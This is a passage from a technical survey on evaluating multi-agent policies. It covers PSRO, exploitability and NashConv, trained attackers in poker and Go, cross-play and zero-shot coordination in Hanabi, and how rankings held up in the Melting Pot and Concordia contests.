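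In two-player zero-sum games, PSRO with a suitable meta-solver converges to a Nash equilibrium, and any equilibrium will do. With other payoffs, PSRO may settle on a poor equilibrium. In the stag hunt, suppose both hunters begin with a policy that picks an animal at random. The best response is to hunt hare, which earns 3, while continuing to pick at random earns 2.5. Hunting hare is then the only equilibrium of the small table and the best response to itself, so the loop stops. It never tests a pair of hunters who always hunt stag, which would earn them 4 each. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) uses correlated equilibria to extend the method to more players and other payoffs, but the equilibrium it reaches may still be a poor one.

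The choice of solver also affects how researchers compare versions of PSRO. A typical program uses the same solver to pick training opponents and to measure the final result, according to *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). If one version uses equal weights for both steps and another uses Nash, a difference in their scores may come from the measurement rather than the policies they found. Wellman and colleagues recommend scoring both versions with the same solver.

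PSRO limits the number of policies but normally still measures every combination of them, as *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) describes. If ten different robots each go from four policies to five, that round adds 8.7 million joint policies. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that training also takes a lot of computation and may fail to find a good response, so when the loop stops, the evaluator knows only that training found nothing better.

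### Choosing the next test as results arrive

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in which each agent performs a set of tasks on its own. In every round, an algorithm picks a task and two agents, receives one noisy score for each agent, and updates its ranking. The ranking's error is averaged over all rounds, so the algorithm does better if it reaches a good ranking early.

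The comparison covered 17 algorithms. In the simulated tests, eight agents took 50 tasks, and their order on each task differed somewhat from their true overall order. The real data were the means and standard deviations of eight agents' scores on 57 Atari games. The table gives the average error over 10,000 rounds for several algorithms. The error runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the top three agents an algorithm missed with how many pairs it put in the wrong order.

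| Algorithm | Simulated, tasks mostly agree | Simulated, tasks disagree more | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Upper confidence bounds (favors agents that score well or have few tests) | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.242 |
| Representative subset of tasks | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |

Plain averaging did very well in the simulations and very badly on Atari, even with each game's scores rescaled to a common range. Elo was never the best of these five methods but was fairly reliable throughout. Nash averaging did poorly in all three settings, probably because its adversary can pick tasks on which the agents rank very differently than they do overall.

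The Atari result is probably biased toward Soft Condorcet Optimization. There was no known true ranking, so Lanctot and colleagues judged the algorithms against the ranking that disagrees least with the individual games, which is what that method is designed to find. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether choosing tests cleverly helps, because most of the algorithms, including Elo and Soft Condorcet Optimization, picked tasks and agents at random and differed only in how they used the scores.

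Eight agents and 57 games make only 456 combinations, because an agent's score doesn't depend on any other agent. All the algorithms that process data in batches could therefore start by sampling every combination, but ten interacting robots would have too many combinations for an evaluator to do this.

### Combinations that nobody plays

A single missing combination can prevent an evaluator from finding a game's equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues describe a game with three identical players and policies A, B and C, in which the evaluator has measured nine of the ten combinations, all except the one with all three policies. If everyone plays A, a player gains by switching to C. If everyone plays C, a player gains by switching to B, and if everyone plays B, by switching to A. The only equilibrium mixes all three policies, and calculating it requires the missing payoffs.

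In that example, the evaluator at least knows that something is missing. Suppose instead that one of the warehouse's 9,765,625 joint policies brings all ten robots to a standstill, and that every other joint policy works normally. Completion would fill in a normal payoff for the joint policy that fails. Searches based on best responses would not be guided toward it, since the robots gain nothing by playing it. Even a search for the worst outcome would not be guided there, because the neighboring joint policies all work normally.

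Trying 100,000 different joint policies at random would take 69 days at a minute each and have a 1% chance of including the bad one. Raising that chance to 95% would require trying 95% of all the joint policies. Random trials can show that dangerous combinations are rare, but not that there are none.

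## How can a policy be tested against opponents and partners it has never met?

A ranking within a fixed pool can miss weaknesses that a new agent would expose, as the adversary did with KataGo. To learn how a policy would do outside the pool, an evaluator can search for the opponent it does worst against, pair it with partners from other training runs, or test it among agents that its designers have never seen.

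### The worst opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy's *exploitability* is the amount by which its payoff against a best response falls short of the value of the game. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. Suppose a player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 a round. The opponent would average 0 by always throwing rock and lose 0.25 by always throwing scissors, so paper is the best response and the policy's exploitability is 0.25. A policy of throwing all three equally often has an exploitability of 0, and a policy of always throwing rock has an exploitability of 1.

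*NashConv* applies the same idea to a joint policy with any number of agents. It adds up what each agent could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their policies:

NashConv(π) = Σ_i [ max over π_i′ of J_i(π_i′, π_−i) − J_i(π) ]

If both players follow the rock-heavy policy, each averages 0 and could gain 0.25, so NashConv is 0.5. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) divides this total by the number of players to get the exploitability of the joint policy, which is again 0.25.

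Suppose three players each show heads or tails. The first scores 1 for matching the second, the second scores 1 for matching the third, and the third scores 1 for differing from the first. If all three show heads, only the third can gain by switching, so NashConv is 1. If each chooses by tossing a fair coin, nobody can gain by switching, so NashConv is 0. *ApproxED* (2023) proposes finding equilibria by repeatedly adjusting a joint policy to reduce an estimate of what the players could gain by switching.

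A NashConv of 0 means that the joint policy is an equilibrium, though it may be a poor one, such as both players hunting hare in the stag hunt. NashConv also covers only one agent switching at a time. To find the worst case for a single policy among several opponents, the evaluator must assume the opponents work together. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* points out that this worst case is no harder to compute than with two players, because one imaginary opponent can control all the others. It matters to a poker player who fears collusion, but it is too pessimistic for a car among ordinary drivers.

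### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Calculating an exact best response requires visiting every decision point in the game. This is barely feasible for two-player limit poker, which has about 10^14 of them, and impossible for the no-limit version, which has about 10^160. Timbers and colleagues instead hold the tested policy fixed and train an opponent to beat it. The opponent combines a neural network with search. It can look up how the tested policy would play each hand, which helps it infer the hidden cards.

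The trained opponent can't earn more on average than a best response would, so its winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability. In games where the exact exploitability is known, the gap between it and this bound varied a lot. The poker game in the last three rows is no-limit hold'em with only four betting options.

| Game | Policy tested | NashConv found by training | Exact NashConv | Share found |
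|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.07 | 4.74 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | A2C, a standard learning program | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93% |
| Liar's dice | A2C | 1.53 | 1.58 | 97% |
| Simplified no-limit hold'em | Random | 8.71 | 8.80 | 99% |
| Simplified no-limit hold'em | Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 100% |
| Simplified no-limit hold'em | Always call | 1.61 | 2.33 | 69% |

Local best response, an older method designed for poker, found 99% of the exact exploitability of a policy that always calls, but only 65% for a random policy. It does so well on the first because it assumes that the opponent will always call. An evaluator should therefore try several kinds of attack and keep the highest result.

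Ordinary matches can hide how weak a policy is. In Leduc poker, A2C was slightly more exploitable than random play. But equilibrium play isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes, so a policy very close to equilibrium won only 0.72 per game against A2C, about 30% of what a best response would have won.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a policy is safe. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of the chess program AlphaZero and attacked snapshots of it. The attacker learned to beat a snapshot taken after 50,000 training steps, but not those taken after 100,000 steps or more. Yet the finished program couldn't beat the stronger levels of Stockfish, another chess program, so better opponents existed. The researchers suspect that their attacker had nothing to learn from because it never won a game.

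Very different policies can also have the same exploitability. A strong chess player who always loses to one line of play is as exploitable as a player who always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs. In Go, their attacker always found a way to beat AlphaZero, but took significantly longer when AlphaZero searched more before each move.

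This measure separates the strong player from the one who resigns, but it depends on the attacker's method as well as on the policy. Attackers also need less training once somebody publishes the attack, as when human players learned the one that beats KataGo. The amount of training needed is therefore more useful for predicting whether ordinary opponents will find a weakness by chance than for judging whether a policy can withstand a determined attacker.

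### Unfamiliar partners

Testing a policy against the worst case works poorly when the other agent is a partner. In the corridor, a robot that always keeps left or always keeps right scores 0 with its worst partner, while a robot that tosses a coin scores 0.5 with any partner. A worst-case test would therefore rank the coin-tossing robot first, although no real partner is trying to block the corridor.

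*Self-play*, in which a policy trains with copies of itself, has the opposite problem that the partner is too familiar. Robots trained together settle on one side and score 1. Garrido-Merchán explains that if one planner controls both robots, the game becomes a single-agent problem with a best value of 1, but that value doesn't determine which side each robot will choose when nobody controls both.

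*Cross-play* pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. Suppose five of ten runs produce robots that keep left and the other five produce robots that keep right. Of the 45 pairs of different runs, 20 agree on a side, so the average cross-play score is 0.44, compared with a self-play score of 1. *Zero-shot coordination* is the ability to cooperate with an independently trained partner at the first meeting. *Ad hoc teamwork* is the broader problem of joining teammates that other people may have designed completely differently.

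Much of the research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a convention that agents could learn in self-play, in which a hint of "blue" means that the partner should play the leftmost card. A newcomer would take the hint to mean only that certain cards are blue. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), each agent trained by a self-play method called SAD coordinated with itself but failed with all the other SAD agents.

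The remedy proposed there, Other-Play, discourages agents from relying on an arbitrary choice between equivalent options. In the corridor, it would swap left and right for one of the robots in half of the training rounds, so two robots that both learned to keep left would average only 0.5. If the robots could also score 0.9 by both turning sideways and squeezing past each other, they would learn to do so with Other-Play. Robots from different runs would then score 0.9 together. Without such an option, Other-Play couldn't help, because left and right would remain equally good.

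*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compares Other-Play with a method that teaches agents to interpret moves without assuming any convention. The table shows their average scores in three-player Hanabi. Clone Bot is a program trained to imitate human players.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning (first level) | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

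Other-Play scores about 3.5 points higher than off-belief learning in self-play but about 3 points lower in cross-play. Other-Play is therefore the better choice here for someone who plans to deploy only copies of one policy. A good cross-play score doesn't guarantee success with other kinds of partner, since off-belief learning loses more than 7 points when it plays with Clone Bot. Its 0.92-point lead over Other-Play in that test is also uncertain, given reported errors of ±0.42 and ±0.25 on the two scores.

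Cross-play scores can also be high because of an accident in the code. Suppose a lab's program lists "keep left" first and breaks ties in favor of the first option. All of the lab's robots will keep left, and their cross-play score will be 1. Another lab whose program lists "keep right" first will also get 1, but robots from the two labs will score 0 together.

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses this problem with Other-Play agents for the cooperative card game Yokai. Its experiments vary the type of neural network and other details of the program, with eight training runs for each version, and pair agents across versions as well as across runs. The comparison excludes versions with poor self-play scores. This is reasonable because a failure with an incompetent partner is little evidence about conventions, but it makes the result depend on the minimum score the researchers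 chose.

### Melting Pot

Cross-play partners still come from one training method. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of games in which agents face partners made by somebody else. The agents under test are the *focal* agents, and the unfamiliar ones are the *background* agents. A *scenario* combines a game with a background population. Designers may train their agents in the game as much as they like, but not with the background agents.

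Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether they will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Melting Pot therefore has *visitor* scenarios, in which background agents are the majority, and *resident* scenarios, in which focal agents are. Another kind of scenario uses only copies of one focal policy, to test whether the policy works if everyone follows it. In a game about controlling chemical reactions, one learning method did well in most scenarios but badly when all the agents were copies, because some of its agents had learned specialized jobs and depended on others to do the rest.

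The score is the average payoff of the m focal agents:

R = (1/m) · Σ J_i, summed over the focal agents only

The score is the average payoff of the focal agents, so if two focal agents earn 6 and 10 while six background agents earn 2 each, the score is 8. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which expanded the set to over 50 games and 250 scenarios, explains that the total payoff of all agents would not work as the score in every game, because it is always zero in zero-sum games. But this average ignores any harm to the background agents, so an evaluator who cares about their payoffs has to measure them separately.

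In the original experiments, Leibo and colleagues trained three learning methods on 21 games. For the games that weren't zero-sum, they also trained "prosocial" versions, which maximized the group's average reward. In Bach or Stravinsky and the stag hunt, the prosocial versions of two methods scored about as well in training as the ordinary versions, but much closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only to cooperate, and background agents exploited them. In Clean Up, where berries grow only if somebody cleans the river, the prosocial versions were the only ones to do significantly better than random. In a kitchen game modeled on Overcooked, a common test of coordination, no method beat random play even with its training partners.

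### The Melting Pot contest

A public contest in 2023 used four of the games and attracted more than 600 participants. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that 73 teams submitted agents for 22 public scenarios, and 23 teams reached the final test on 51 held-out scenarios. Eight teams beat the best existing baseline in each stage. However, 12 of the 51 scenarios were not entirely new to the entrants, because teams had received scores on them for ten days and could adjust their agents in response.

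The team that won the 2023 Melting Pot Contest didn't use learning, but wrote a separate set of rules for each game. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how the team's agents recognized one another. In Territory: Rooms, where players claim walls and can attack their neighbors, each agent began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. Any neighbor that didn't perform the sequence had to be a background agent, so the team's agents tried to attack it. In a berry-planting game, another leading team tried to have its agents identify themselves by turning blue, but it mixed up the color codes and did poorly.

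These tricks worked because the contest put several agents from the same team into many scenarios and counted only those agents' payoffs. The agents could therefore score well by cooperating with each other against strangers, although the organizers wanted to reward behavior that also benefits others.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used labels showing which social abilities each scenario required to estimate how likely each entry was to have each ability and how well it did when none was needed. High-scoring entries stood out most when no social ability was needed, while some lower-scoring ones were better at following conventions or returning favors. The estimates are rough because some abilities mattered in only a few scenarios, and the analysis kept only seven of the 16 labels. But they support the suspicion that a high score did not always mean good cooperation.

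### The Concordia contest

Concordia is a similar test for agents built on language models. In its 2024 contest, agents with partly overlapping interests haggled over fruit, organized strikes, agreed on a pub, negotiated an alliance between villages and played social dilemmas on a reality show. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams competed only on the code around it.

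On 14 held-out scenarios, the average score was 0.426 on a 0-to-1 scale. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent". Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios, which suggests that they had overfitted their agents to those scenarios. The results are weak evidence of what today's much stronger models could score, but the contest is a useful test of whether rankings carry over.

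The five leading agents and the baseline then played one another in a final round. The last column gives their ranking, which was the same under three voting rules.

| Entry | Place on held-out scenarios | Elo on held-out scenarios | Elo in the final | Place in the final by voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun | 4 | 1564 | 1561 | 1 |
| fluffy | 2 | 1577 | 1538 | 2 |
| hgyun | 5 | 1562 | 1533 | 3 |
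| SSCT | 3 | 1566 | 1476 | 5 |
| Baseline | 16 | 1477 | 1459 | 6 |
| in2ai | 1 | 1588 | 1433 | 4 |

The leader on the held-out scenarios ranked last by Elo in the final, behind the baseline. Seven of the ten pairs among the five leading entries changed order. Some reordering was likely, because only 26 Elo points separated first place from fifth on the held-out scenarios, giving the first-place entry a 54% chance of doing better than the fifth. This doesn't so easily explain why the leader fell behind the baseline, since it had been 111 points ahead. However, the voting rules ranked it fourth in the final, rather than last.

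The ranking method made a large difference on the held-out scenarios too. When Smith and colleagues ranked the same results in several other ways, the eventual winner came second under Copeland's rule, fourth under repeated maximal lotteries, eighth under ranked pairs, and thirteenth when every run counted as a separate election.

### Who chooses the strangers?

An evaluator can unintentionally determine how policies rank by choosing the held-out agents. For example, the policies might play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against three kinds of background agent.

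| Background agent | Score of a constant defector | Score of tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50 | 30 |
| Always defects | 10 | 9 |
| Cooperates until the other defects, then always defects | 14 | 30 |

If each kind of agent appears once, the defector averages 24.7 and tit-for-tat 23. Adding a second unforgiving agent changes the averages to 22 and 24.8, putting tit-for-tat ahead. The public scenarios in the Melting Pot contest included all three kinds of agent, and three of the six scenarios for this game used unforgiving ones, some of which tolerated a defection or two first. The rules of the game don't determine the right proportion of each kind.

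Designers have several ways to produce varied partners. For Melting Pot, designers chose a behavior, rewarded an agent for producing it, and sometimes combined several learned behaviors with simple code. One such agent cleans the river only when others are cleaning. They then watched each agent play 10 to 30 games and rejected it if it didn't behave as intended. Concordia based its background agents on common human patterns, such as naive altruism and stubbornness. Both approaches cover behaviors that a designer has thought of. Separate training runs can produce unexpected behaviors, but only of the kinds that the training method tends to find. Programs that imitate people are closer to human partners, and other contestants' entries bring in ideas that the organizers didn't have.

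The usual error bars don't reflect the choice of background agents. In the Melting Pot contest, the leading teams' confidence intervals barely overlapped, and their order stayed the same when the organizers used only the middle half of the episode scores. These checks show that luck within the 51 scenarios doesn't explain the ranking, but a different set of background agents could still change it. Trivedi and colleagues drew the held-out agents from the same general types as the public ones, so the contest didn't test policies against a very different population.

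An evaluator can get some idea of how much a ranking depends on the choice of background populations by leaving out one at a time and ranking the policies again. A stronger check is to have a separate group build a second population without seeing the first. If the two populations give different rankings, the evaluator should report which partners each policy works well with, so that someone who knows which partners to expect can weight the results accordingly.
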